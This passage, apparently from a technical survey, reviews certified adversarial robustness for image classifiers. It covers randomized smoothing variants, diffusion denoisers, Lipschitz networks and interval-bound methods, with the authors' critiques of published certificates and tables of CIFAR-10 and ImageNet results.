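These volumes are a poor measure of R. They are computed from a lower bound that rises and then falls as R grows, so the procedure replaces R with a smaller radius whenever that gives a better bound. For CIFAR-10 with k = 450, the radius it uses is never above k/(2d), or 0.073, so a network with a much larger certified radius would get the same reported volume. Pfrommer and colleagues report that the radii in the projected space are similar to those of ordinary smoothing.

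### Averaging groups of pixels

Goli and Farnia (2024), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Partition-based Randomized Smoothing*, replace each noisy pixel with the average of its super-pixel, a group of similar neighbouring pixels. This extends the block averaging discussed earlier to groups that follow the outlines of objects. On ImageNet they use 1,000 groups of about 50 pixels, so averaging would reduce independent noise by a factor of seven.

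For a fixed partition, their guarantee covers every δ with ‖Aδ‖₂ ≤ R, where A is the averaging step. This is correct if A replaces every pixel with its group's mean. If A outputs each mean only once, as their matrix definition suggests, the stated region is too large. For example, if one group covers the whole image, brightening every pixel by ε shifts the mean by ε, but the noise in that mean has a standard deviation of only σ/√d. This problem doesn't affect the radius used in their experiments, which is the ordinary one.

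Averaging preserves the effect of brightening every pixel equally, so for given σ and p1 the ℓ∞ radius is still σΦ⁻¹(p1)/√d. For equal groups, averaging first and then adding the noise to the k means is equivalent to adding more noise to the full image before averaging, as with the thumbnails earlier, and gives the same ℓ∞ radius. Lowering the dimension here is therefore equivalent to using the larger σ that averaging lets the classifier tolerate.

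Because super-pixels change with the image, Goli and Farnia prove a second guarantee for them. It requires the averaging matrix to change by at most ρ‖x − x′‖₂ between any two images x and x′, and it multiplies the radius by 1 − ρ. However, pixels can be grouped in only finitely many ways, and a continuous function over all images that takes finitely many values must be constant. The condition therefore allows only the same partition for every image.

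No such condition is necessary if the algorithm computes the groups from each noisy copy, because grouping, averaging and classifying then form one base classifier, and the ordinary certificate applies. Goli and Farnia do describe a partition of the noisy pixels. However, the noise then influences the groups. An algorithm that groups pixels by similar noisy intensity also groups similar errors, so averaging cancels less of the noise than it would if the errors were independent.

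In their experiments on CIFAR-10 and on ten ImageNet classes, certified accuracy was higher than with ordinary smoothing at the same σ. The advantage grew with the noise until the noise was too strong for the classifier to work accurately.

### Two half-size images

Dual smoothing (Xia and colleagues) splits an image into two sub-images with m and n pixels. One sub-image takes the pixels on one diagonal of every 2 × 2 block, and the other takes the rest. A separate classifier classifies each sub-image under Gaussian noise, and the method returns the label whose two probabilities have the largest sum.

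Let a and b be the probabilities of the top label on the two sub-images. With two classes, the label changes only when the sum of the attacked probabilities falls to 1, which requires

‖δ₁‖₂ + ‖δ₂‖₂ ≥ σ(Φ⁻¹(a) + Φ⁻¹(b)),

where δ₁ and δ₂ are the parts of the perturbation in the two sub-images. For a given total length, the attacker makes this sum largest by splitting the perturbation equally. The certified Euclidean radius is therefore

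(σ/√2)(Φ⁻¹(a) + Φ⁻¹(b)),

or √2·σΦ⁻¹(a) if a = b. At equal σ and equal probabilities, this is √2 times the ordinary radius. The ℓ∞ radius gains the same factor, because each half has only d/2 coordinates.

Xia and colleagues describe the gain as an upper limit on the ℓ2 radius that falls as 1/√m + 1/√n instead of 1/√d. For equal halves, this sum is 2.83/√d, which is the same order as 1/√d with a larger constant. Their formula extends the bound of Wu and colleagues, so it too falls with d only if the total noise stays fixed, as in their plot. With fixed noise per pixel, the limit is about 7.1σ in any dimension, √2 times the ordinary 5σ. If each half-size image received as much total noise as the full image, the limit would be twice the ordinary one, but only because the noise in each pixel would be √2 times larger.

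Equal probabilities are also hard to achieve, because each classifier receives half the pixels. For the uniformly grey images, halving the number of pixels divides Φ⁻¹(p1) by √2, which exactly cancels the gain. Splitting an image into J equal parts reduces the ℓ∞ penalty to √(d/J), but for the grey images it also divides Φ⁻¹(p1) by √J, so the two effects again cancel.

Dual smoothing can therefore help only if networks make poor use of the duplicate information in neighbouring pixels, and the measurements suggest that they do. The results for networks trained with Gaussian noise were as follows.

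| Dataset | Method | σ | Standard accuracy | Average certified ℓ2 radius |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | ordinary | 0.25 | 76.2% | 0.43 |
| CIFAR-10 | dual | 0.18 | 83.4% | 0.50 |
| CIFAR-10 | dual | 0.25 | 78.1% | 0.56 |
| ImageNet | ordinary | 0.50 | 57.2% | 0.73 |
| ImageNet | dual | 0.36 | 61.6% | 0.73 |
| ImageNet | dual | 0.50 | 54.0% | 0.84 |

At equal σ, removing half the pixels lowered accuracy by 3.2 points on ImageNet and did not lower it on CIFAR-10. At an ℓ2 radius of 2.0, dual smoothing certified 21.0% of ImageNet images and ordinary smoothing certified none. The ordinary method used σ of at most 0.5, for which the sampling cap is 1.9, so it could not have certified a radius of 2.0 for any image. The cap for dual smoothing is about 2.7. An informative comparison would have run ordinary smoothing at σ = 1.

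### More noise in some pixels than in others

Adding more noise to pixels is a gentler alternative to discarding them. *Towards Strong Certified Defense with Universal Asymmetric Randomization* (Hong, Kundu and colleagues, 2025) gives a general rule for such anisotropic noise in a framework called UCAN. Let the noise in pixel i be σᵢ times a common noise distribution whose certified ℓp radius is R. Dividing each pixel by its σᵢ makes the noise equal again, so the certificate covers every perturbation δ for which the vector with entries δᵢ/σᵢ has ℓp norm at most R.

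This region is a stretched ball, whose size can be expressed as one number in several ways. Hong and colleagues obtain an ordinary ℓp guarantee by multiplying R by the smallest σᵢ. They also report R times the geometric mean of the σᵢ, which measures the region's volume. This second number is never smaller than the first, but it is not a radius within which the label is guaranteed to stay the same.

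For Gaussian noise and an ℓ∞ attacker, the minimum is too pessimistic. The worst perturbation changes every pixel by ε, so the exact certified radius is

Φ⁻¹(p1) / √(Σ 1/σᵢ²).

Pixels with very large noise contribute almost nothing to the sum. If k pixels have noise σ and the noise in the others goes to infinity, the formula becomes σΦ⁻¹(p1)/√k, as it would if the classifier received only those k pixels.

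For example, take a 224 × 224 image with an object that covers 3,072 of its 150,528 coordinates. Let σᵢ be 0.5 on the object and 5 elsewhere, with p1 = 0.99.

| Measure of the region | Value |
|---|---|
| ℓ∞ radius from the smallest σᵢ | 0.76/255 |
| exact ℓ∞ radius | 4.4/255 |
| geometric-mean measure, scaled to ℓ∞ | 7.3/255 |

An ℓ∞ attack of 5/255 can leave the certified region, even though the geometric-mean measure is larger than that.

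The theorem of Blum and colleagues covers this noise because the noise distribution is the same for every input. For any k coordinates, the theorem requires noise of order ε√k in at least one of them. The object's 3,072 coordinates can therefore have much less noise than an average over the whole image would suggest, but no less than an image of the object alone would need.

A fixed noise pattern helps only if the object is always in the same place. UCAN offers a fixed pattern with less noise in the centre, a pattern learned for a whole dataset, and a network that produces the noise levels and an offset for each image. The first two have valid certificates. The per-image version has the problem described earlier for input-dependent σ(x). Hong and colleagues call it sound because the noise depends only on the clean image, but a deployed classifier has no access to that image.

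The offset can make this fail badly. Suppose the noise network adds a million to every pixel if it classifies the image as a cat and subtracts a million otherwise, with σ = 1,000. The base classifier reads the sign, so p1 is practically 1, and the procedure certifies a Euclidean radius of about 3,800. But the noise network is making the decision, and a tiny perturbation may be able to fool it.

Hong and colleagues report relative improvements of up to 182.6% in certified accuracy at large radii. Their procedure can return either the ℓp radius or the geometric-mean measure.

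### A mask from a noisy first look

Lyu, Shaikh and colleagues (2024), in *Adaptive Randomized Smoothing*, let the noise depend on the image in a way that keeps the certificate valid. Their classifier looks at the image twice. The first look adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ₁ to every pixel. From this noisy copy alone, a network computes a mask w with a value between 0 and 1 for each pixel. The second look multiplies the image by the mask and adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation

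σ₂ · ‖w‖₂/√d

in every pixel. The more the mask removes, the less noise the second look needs. The base classifier then receives a weighted average of the two looks.

The attacker can try to change the mask as well as the final label. To account for both, Lyu and colleagues use a composition theorem from differential privacy, which limits how much an observer can learn from a series of noisy answers. An ℓ∞ perturbation of size ε shifts the first look by at most μ₁ = ε√d/σ₁ standard deviations. The first look fixes the mask w, and the masked perturbation then has ℓ₂ length at most ε‖w‖₂. The noise in the second look scales with ‖w‖₂, so the perturbation shifts that look by at most μ₂ = ε√d/σ₂ standard deviations, whatever the mask.

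The theorem states that the two looks together distinguish the clean from the attacked image no better than a single Gaussian measurement shifted by

√(μ₁² + μ₂²)

standard deviations. This holds even though the result of the first look determines the second. Any function of the two looks, including the base classifier, can only lose information. With two classes, the certified ℓ∞ radius is therefore

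Φ⁻¹(p1) / √(d(1/σ₁² + 1/σ₂²)).

In the experiments σ₁ = σ₂ = √2·σ, which makes the radius σΦ⁻¹(p1)/√d, the same as for ordinary smoothing with σ. The formula still contains √d, and the whole benefit comes from a cleaner image. If a perfect mask keeps k of the d coordinates, averaging the two looks leaves noise of

σ · √(2/(1 + d/k))

on those coordinates. For 8/255 at p1 = 0.99 on a 224 × 224 image, σ has to be 5.2. If the object covers 3,072 coordinates, the noise on it is only 1.05, compared with 0.75 for an image of the object alone. The cost of the irrelevant pixels never exceeds a factor of √2, however large the image.

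But the mask has to come from a first look with σ₁ = 7.4. Averaging over the object's 3,072 values only reduces that noise to 0.13. In such a noisy copy, a network might find a region much brighter than its surroundings, but probably not one that differs only in fine texture. As d grows at a fixed ℓ∞ radius, the first look gets noisier, so the difficulty becomes locating the object rather than recognising it.

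The theorem of Yang and colleagues allows noise that varies with the input, so it covers this scheme. The scheme does not contradict the theorem because σ₁ is so large that two images differing in one masked pixel are nearly indistinguishable, which violates the accuracy condition. The scheme does not help against ℓ2 attackers, who can put the whole perturbation on pixels that the mask keeps.

To test the dependence on dimension, Lyu and colleagues placed CIFAR-10 images at random positions along the edges of larger background photographs. At σ = 1, the standard accuracy of ordinary smoothing fell from 48.0% without a background to 33.8% on 96 × 96 images, while that of adaptive smoothing rose from 49.3% to 56.3%. The rise is partly due to holding σ fixed, which shrinks the ℓ∞ radius by a factor of three. Doubling σ whenever the image side doubles keeps the ℓ∞ radius the same for a given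 p1. With σ scaled this way, their figures compare as follows.

| Image | σ | Ordinary smoothing | Adaptive smoothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32 × 32 | 0.25 | 70.6% | 72.6% |
| 64 × 64 | 0.50 | 63.0% | 69.9% |
| 32 × 32 | 0.50 | 63.6% | 64.0% |
| 64 × 64 | 1.00 | 41.3% | 50.4% |

Adaptive smoothing still loses accuracy as irrelevant pixels are added, but much less than ordinary smoothing does. This agrees with the formula, which gives noise of 0.32 and 0.63 on the object in the two larger images. The evaluation used 200 test images, and the standard deviations over three training runs ranged from 0.9 to 2.5 points.

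The largest gain came on CelebA, a set of face photographs, where the task was to tell whether the mouth was slightly open in a randomly cropped 160 × 160 image. At σ = 0.5 and an ℓ∞ radius of 0.004 (about 1/255), certified accuracy rose from 45.0% to 79.3%. A single mask learned for the whole dataset did not help, because the mouth's position varied. On unmodified ImageNet the gains were small, for example from 21.7% to 23.1% at a radius of 0.005 with σ = 1. Certifying a 32 × 32 image took about 26 seconds instead of 12.

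### Discarding noisy copies

Another change is to discard noisy copies on which the network is unsure and count votes only among the rest. Khilji, Furutanpey and Dustdar (2026), in *The Geometry of Randomized Smoothing on Feasible Sets*, show that putting the resulting vote shares into the Gaussian formula can give a false certificate. The formula limits how fast the probability of a fixed set of noisy copies can change as the image moves. That limit does not apply to a share among the retained copies, which is a ratio of two such probabilities whose denominator also changes.

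Their counterexample has one pixel, two labels and σ = 1. The network's confidence in label 1 at the value u is 9^u/(1 + 9^u), and the filter keeps a noisy copy only if the confidence in either label exceeds 0.9. This retains the values below −1, which get label 0, and those above 1, which get label 1. For an image at −0.1, the two retained sets have probabilities

Φ(−0.9) = 0.184 and Φ(−1.1) = 0.136.

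Label 0 therefore receives 57.6% of the retained votes, and the standard formula gives a radius of Φ⁻¹(0.576) = 0.19. By symmetry, the label changes at 0, which is only 0.1 away. The classifier returns label 1 at 0.01, well inside the supposed radius.

To correct the certificate, Khilji and colleagues keep the discarded copies in the denominator. Let s₁ and s₂ be the probabilities that a noisy copy passes the filter and also receives the top label or the runner-up. The valid radius is

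(σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(s₁) − Φ⁻¹(s₂)).

In the example, this is (−0.9 + 1.1)/2 = 0.1, the exact distance to the boundary. The correction doesn't change the predictions, because dividing both probabilities by the same number preserves their order. It needs no further runs of the network. It treats a discarded copy as having an extra label, so filtering does not avoid the dimension limits.

When a filter discards some noisy copies, the vote shares among the rest cannot certify any positive radius on their own. If the filter in the example keeps only values below −t or above t, an image about 2.3/t from the boundary already gets 99% of the retained votes, and this distance can be made arbitrarily small by increasing t. The substitution is valid if the set of retained copies is convex, meaning it contains the straight line between any two of its points. A confidence filter generally keeps separate regions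 for different labels, as in the example. Projecting, averaging or masking a noisy copy does not cause this problem, because every copy is still counted.

Khilji and colleagues also tested a released CIFAR-10 model with a confidence threshold of 0.9 and σ = 0.25. At a Euclidean radius of 0.5, the invalid formula gave a certified accuracy of 60.1%. The corrected certificate gave 32.0%, less than the 39.2% for the same network without a filter. For 12 of 128 images chosen in advance, they found a perturbation inside the reported radius that changed the label. When they compared nine threshold settings, not filtering worked best.

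## Certified accuracy measured on image benchmarks

Published ℓ∞ radii for randomized smoothing are usually certified Euclidean radii divided by √d. On CIFAR-10, an ℓ∞ radius of 2/255 requires a Euclidean radius of 0.435, and 8/255 requires 1.74. On 224 × 224 ImageNet images, 1/255 requires 1.52, 2/255 requires 3.04, and 4/255 requires 6.09. With 100,000 samples, the largest Euclidean radius that can be certified is 3.8σ, so σ must be at least 0.46 for 8/255 on CIFAR-10, and at least 0.4, 0.8 and 1.6 for the three ImageNet radii. The main ImageNet experiments use σ no larger than 1, so they certify no images at 4/255.

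### Adversarial training of the smoothed classifier

Salman and colleagues used the same certificate as Cohen and colleagues but changed the training. For each training image, they search for a small perturbation that lowers the correct label's average score over a few noisy copies. They then train the network on noisy copies of the perturbed image. Averaging the scores before computing the loss is essential. Averaging the losses of the separate copies instead attacks the base classifier, and Cohen and colleagues had found such attacks ineffective against the smoothed classifier.

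At a radius of 2/255 on CIFAR-10, the best of their networks had a certified accuracy of 68.2% and a standard accuracy of 86.2%. Some of the networks they considered were pretrained on ImageNet or trained on additional unlabelled images. For networks without extra data, Blum and colleagues take a certified accuracy of 60.8% and a standard accuracy of 82.1% from the released results. They trained their own network with TRADES, a loss that penalises differences between the outputs for a noisy image and for a perturbed version of it. This raised certified accuracy to 62.6% but lowered standard accuracy to 78.8%.

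Both networks trained without extra data are ResNet-110s with σ = 0.12. At this noise level, 2/255 is just below the largest radius that 100,000 noisy copies of an image can certify. Certifying an image at 2/255 requires p1 to be at least 0.99985, so no more than three of the 100,000 copies may receive a different label.

Certified accuracy is much lower at 8/255, which corresponds to a Euclidean radius of 1.75. Cohen and colleagues certify 10% of CIFAR-10 images at this radius, and Salman and colleagues certify 24%, or 25% with extra data. Standard accuracy has already fallen to 57.4% for their best network at a Euclidean radius of 1.0 (4.6/255), and it is probably no higher for their best network at 8/255.

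The attack that Salman and colleagues use in training also helps to explain why the earlier networks did worse. It lowers the accuracy of Cohen and colleagues' smoothed CIFAR-10 classifiers below the accuracy that Salman and colleagues certify for their own. Accuracy under attack is an upper limit on true robust accuracy, so the earlier classifiers were themselves less robust, and a tighter certificate could not have closed the gap. The attack is Euclidean, so this comparison does not measure how much the conversion to ℓ∞ loses.

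### A denoiser in front of the classifier

Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2022), in *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!*, obtained better results at small radii from networks that others had already trained. They use a diffusion model, which generates images by removing Gaussian noise and has learned to do so at many noise levels. For a given σ, they find the step of the model's noise schedule at which

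(1 − α)/α = σ²,

where α is the share of the original signal's variance that remains at that step. Multiplying the noisy copy by √α then gives an input of the kind the model was trained on. The model estimates the clean image in a single step, and an ordinary classifier labels the estimate. Denoiser and classifier together form one base classifier, so the Gaussian certificate applies unchanged.

The CIFAR-10 evaluation used 100,000 noise samples per image. The best classifier tested at small radii is a vision transformer, pretrained on a larger image collection and fine-tuned on denoised images. At σ = 0.25, it has a standard accuracy of 91.2% and a certified accuracy of 65.5% at a Euclidean radius of 0.5, which guarantees an ℓ∞ radius of 2.3/255. A convolutional network trained only on CIFAR-10 and fine-tuned the same way has a standard accuracy of 85.9% and a certified accuracy of 63.8%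 at the same radius. Adversarial training without extra data gives 75.6% and 57.6%, respectively.

The denoiser's advantage at small radii therefore does not require extra data, but it does depend on much larger models, since the diffusion model alone has 50 million parameters and a ResNet-110 has fewer than 2 million. At 4.6/255, the denoiser no longer has higher certified accuracy. Without extra data, it reaches 36.4%, compared with 38.3% for adversarial training, although its standard accuracy is still much higher (74.5% against 57.4%). Certified accuracy cannot rise with the radius, so none of these denoised classifiers can exceed 36.4% at 8/255.

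On ImageNet, Carlini and colleagues combined a 552-million-parameter diffusion model with a 305-million-parameter classifier that was again pretrained on extra data. They tested 1,000 images, using 10,000 samples for each. The table gives certified accuracy, with standard accuracy in brackets, for their method and for three methods that used no extra data. Carlini and colleagues took the figures for those three methods from the original papers.

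| Euclidean radius | ℓ∞ radius | Training with noise | Adversarial training | Ensemble (DRT) | Diffusion denoiser |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.33/255 | 49% (67%) | 56% (65%) | 46.8% (52.2%) | 71.1% (82.8%) |
| 1.5 | 0.99/255 | 29% (57%) | 37% (54%) | 39.8% (49.8%) | 38.1% (77.1%) |
| 2.0 | 1.3/255 | 19% (44%) | 27% (40%) | 30.4% (49.8%) | 29.5% (60.0%) |
| 3.0 | 2.0/255 | 12% (44%) | 20% (40%) | 23.4% (49.8%) | 13.1% (60.0%) |

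The Euclidean result with 71.1% certified accuracy gives an ℓ∞ radius of only a third of one intensity level. At an ℓ∞ radius of 1/255, the best methods certify just under 40% of images. Salman and colleagues certify 17% at the largest Euclidean radius they report, 3.5, which gives an ℓ∞ radius of 2.3/255.

Carlini and colleagues suspect that the denoiser falls behind at large radii because it fills very noisy images with features of the wrong class. The number of samples probably also contributes. Certifying a radius of 3.0 at σ = 1 requires that at most three of 10,000 noisy copies receive a different label. With 100,000 copies, the limit would be about 100. An image with a true error rate of 0.1% would then have a fair chance of being certified, compared with about a 1% chance with 10,000 copies.

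### How accuracy falls as the noise grows

The same ImageNet denoiser and classifier, run at three noise levels, show the trade-off within one family of models.

| σ | Standard accuracy | Certified at 0.33/255 | at 0.66/255 | at 0.99/255 | at 2.0/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 82.8% | 71.1% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.50 | 77.1% | 67.8% | 54.3% | 38.1% | 0% |
| 1.00 | 60.0% | 50.0% | 42.0% | 35.5% | 13.1% |

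Without noise, the classifier's accuracy is 88.6%. The zeros in certified accuracy occur because 10,000 samples allow a certified radius of at most 3.2σ. They don't measure how robust the smoothed classifier is beyond that radius.

Accuracy falls more on CIFAR-10 than on ImageNet at the same σ. Before fine-tuning, the vision transformer's accuracy on CIFAR-10 is 97.9% without noise, 88.1% at σ = 0.25, 77.0% at σ = 0.5 and 49.5% at σ = 1. This fits the argument that larger images tolerate more noise, although the two datasets and models differ in too many ways for a clean test. But an ImageNet image needs seven times the σ of a CIFAR-10 image for the same ℓ∞ radius, and it does not appear to tolerate seven times as much noise.

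In a cleaner test, Blum and colleagues enlarged CIFAR-10 images from 32 × 32 to 48 × 48 and 64 × 64 pixels. They raised the noise level σ in proportion, from 0.12 to 0.18 and 0.24, and also scaled the perturbations used in training. The three curves of certified accuracy against ℓ∞ radius were similar. They present this as support for their theorem, because the certified ℓ∞ radius behaves like σ/√d, where d is the number of coordinates. But the result also counts against their prediction that the required noise must eventually make classifiers trivial, since doubling the noise reduced accuracy only slightly when the number of coordinates quadrupled. Enlarged images contain no new detail, so averaging over blocks of pixels can remove the additional noise.

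Some of the accuracy lost at a given σ comes from the denoiser rather than the noise. Carlini and colleagues trained one CIFAR-10 denoiser only on noise of σ = 0.5 and another on the usual wide range of noise levels. At σ = 0.5, a classifier recognised 60.1% of the images cleaned by the first denoiser and 72.3% of those cleaned by the second.

The denoising method also affects accuracy. Diffusion models usually remove noise in many small steps and add a little fresh noise at each one, which tends to introduce false details. Carlini and colleagues found that a single step preserved the class better. A multi-step method that adds no fresh noise did better still. At σ = 1, it raised a convolutional network's accuracy on denoised CIFAR-10 images from 35.8% to 53.8%, but required 35 runs of the diffusion model per noisy copy. The noisy images therefore contained more information about the class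 than the single-step pipeline used.

### Denoising and faster certificates in 2025 and 2026

Diffusion denoisers have remained a common component. *Dual Randomized Smoothing* (2025) uses them to build its base classifiers and varies the noise level between inputs. It is unrelated to the method of the same name that splits an image into two halves. *Adaptive Diffusion Denoised Smoothing* (2025) certifies a denoising process with many steps, each guided by the input image. It treats each step as another noisy observation of the image and extends the composition argument of Lyu and colleagues from two observations to many. More steps can produce a better image, but all steps share one noise budget, and the dimension factor remains.

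*Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (Lin, Mazumder and colleagues, 2026) reports higher certified accuracy than standard smoothing on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, without noise training, and speedups of up to 494 times on small devices. These results are not comparable with the others because the method samples from an approximation instead of measuring the label probabilities under noise. It runs the network once on the clean image and uses derivatives at that point to approximate how noise would change the outputs. The confidence bound accounts for the sampling error but not the approximation error.

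That second error can be large. The approximation assumes short noise vectors, but at σ = 0.25 a noisy CIFAR-10 image is at a distance of about 14 from the original. Suppose a network gives one label to every point within 0.1 of the image and another label everywhere else, and its outputs hardly vary within that distance. The derivatives at the image are then near zero, so the method treats noise as having almost no effect and can report a radius far above 0.1. But almost every noisy copy gets the other label. Lin and colleagues show that ordinary smoothing certifies few images for networks trained without noise. If most noisy copies do get other labels, a high estimate of p1 for the same network and noise must be wrong.

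### Networks with a built-in Lipschitz bound

A network can also have a Euclidean certificate without any noise. If its score for a label changes by at most K per unit of distance, where K is a Lipschitz constant, then a score m above the decision threshold guarantees a radius of m/K. Multiplying the layers' Lipschitz constants gives an upper bound on K for the whole network, but this bound is often far too large. Layers that preserve distances exactly avoid this problem.

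*LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) scales such networks to two billion parameters. Its training updates keep the weight matrices orthogonal, so multiplying by them preserves length. To combine information from neighbouring pixels, the network shifts some feature maps by one position. Hu and colleagues prove that a convolution that acts on one channel at a time and wraps around at the edges preserves distances only if it is such a shift, possibly with a change of sign.

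They report CIFAR-10 results at a Euclidean radius of 108/255, which converts to an ℓ∞ radius of 1.95/255. The next table compares these results with those of smoothing and of two methods that directly bound the effect of ℓ∞ perturbations.

| Certificate | Model | Extra data | ℓ∞ radius | Standard accuracy | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| smoothing, TRADES | ResNet-110 | no | 2/255 | 78.8% | 62.6% |
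| smoothing, denoiser | 86M parameters | no | 2.3/255 | 85.9% | 63.8% |
| smoothing, denoiser | 137M parameters | yes | 2.3/255 | 91.2% | 65.5% |
| Lipschitz, LipNeXt | 64M parameters | no | 1.95/255 | 81.5% | 45.9% |
| Lipschitz, AOL | 136M parameters | no | 1.95/255 | 71.6% | 49.0% |
| Lipschitz, LipNeXt | 512M parameters | synthetic images | 1.95/255 | 92.7% | 55.8% |
| convex relaxation | one network | no | 2/255 | 68.3% | 53.9% |
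| convex relaxation | ensemble | no | 2/255 | 64.1% | 63.6% |
| interval bounds | one network | no | 2/255 | 70.2% | 50.0% |

Without extra data, smoothing achieves certified accuracy at least 13 points higher than the Lipschitz networks, at a slightly larger radius. Both methods use Euclidean certificates and are tested on the same images, so neither the conversion nor the task can explain the gap. Lipschitz networks are not at a disadvantage in principle, because Salman and colleagues' derivation of the Gaussian certificate turns every smoothed two-class classifier into a function with Lipschitz constant 1. The gap must come from which functions these architectures can represent and how well training finds them.

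On ImageNet the gap is larger. At a Euclidean radius of 1 (an ℓ∞ radius of 0.66/255), the two-billion-parameter LipNeXt has 22.4% certified accuracy and 41.0% standard accuracy without extra data. The much smaller ResNet-50 that Cohen and colleagues trained with noise in 2019 has 37% certified accuracy and 57% standard accuracy. LipNeXt improves on the 14.2% certified accuracy of an earlier Lipschitz network, and its accuracy was still rising with width in tests on 400 ImageNet classes.

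A Lipschitz certificate holds with certainty and takes a single run of the network. Hu and colleagues consider smoothing unsuitable for security-critical uses because it can certify a non-robust image, even if the chance is below 0.1%. Smoothing is also much slower. At the speed Carlini and colleagues report, processing 100,000 noisy copies of one CIFAR-10 image takes about two minutes on a data-centre GPU.

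### Bounds computed directly for ℓ∞

Interval bound propagation starts with the range x ± ε for every pixel and computes each neuron's possible range, layer by layer. If the right label's lowest possible score exceeds every other label's highest, no ℓ∞ perturbation of size ε changes the prediction. For a linear classifier, this method gives the exact ℓ∞ radius.

With more layers, the ranges become too wide because the method ignores how neurons vary together. Suppose a layer multiplies four inputs by an orthogonal matrix with entries ±1/2, and the next layer applies the inverse. Together the two layers leave the inputs unchanged, but each doubles the computed ranges, so the final ranges are four times too wide. With d inputs and entries of ±1/√d, they are d times too wide. Certified training therefore favours networks whose ranges stay tight, which restricts what they can learn. Convex relaxation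 accounts for some of the dependence between neurons and usually gives tighter bounds, but it takes more computation.

At 2/255, smoothing's advantage is mainly in standard accuracy. The ensemble trained with convex relaxation classifies only 64.1% of the images correctly but certifies nearly all of those. At 8/255, the ranking changes, and networks trained with interval bounds have certified more CIFAR-10 images than the 24% to 25% that Salman and colleagues certified with smoothing. The computation these methods require is an obstacle to using them on large images. Cullen and colleagues describe bound propagation as infeasible for complex architectures or high-dimensional data.

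Lipschitz networks can also be designed for ℓ∞ distance, which removes the conversion factor. In the usual design, the absolute values of the weights entering each neuron add up to at most 1, and each neuron then applies the same simple function, such as setting negative values to zero. If no pixel changes by more than ε, neither does the output. In 2022, Zhang and colleagues used Boolean functions, whose inputs are all 0 or 1, to study the limits of Lipschitz networks. A short argument gives a limit for the usual design that depends on dimension.

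A pixel's influence on a neuron is the largest change in the neuron per unit change in that pixel alone. For a first-layer neuron, each pixel's influence is at most the absolute value of its weight, and these values add up to at most 1. Each later neuron combines earlier ones with weights whose absolute values also add up to at most 1, so the pixels' influences on it total at most 1. With d pixels, at least one therefore has an influence of at most 1/d on the output.

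Suppose a black-and-white image is labeled by whether more than half of its pixels are white. For every pixel, there are two images with opposite labels that differ only in that pixel. For the least influential pixel, the outputs at the two images differ by at most 1/d, so one of the images has a certified radius of at most 1/(2d), or 0.04/255 for an image the size of those in CIFAR-10. Gaussian smoothing could certify up to 2.3/255 on such a pair, since the images are a Euclidean distance of 1 apart. A classifier that compares the median pixel value with 1/2 has a radius of 1/2 in any dimension.

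ℓ∞-distance networks avoid this limit by replacing the weighted sum in each neuron with ‖x − w‖∞, the largest coordinate difference from a stored vector w. Such a neuron also changes by at most ε, but every pixel can have an influence of 1 on it. The limit also does little harm when classes differ in many pixels at once. For the uniformly grey images, a plain average satisfies the weight condition and has the largest possible radius.

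### Accuracy under attack

The certified accuracies at 8/255 are all far below the standard accuracy of an ordinary network. Results from adversarial training suggest that the task itself allows higher robust accuracy. The best adversarially trained networks correctly classify more than half of the CIFAR-10 test images under the strongest known attacks at 8/255. If most of those images would withstand every perturbation of that size, the task allows at least twice the accuracy that Salman and colleagues certify.

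A failed attack is weaker evidence of robustness than a certificate, because it may only mean that the attack was poor. For example, when Salman and colleagues estimated the smoothed classifier's gradient from a single noisy copy of the input, their attack did worse than an ordinary attack on the base classifier. The attack grew stronger as they used more copies, up to about 128, and the classifier's apparent robustness fell.
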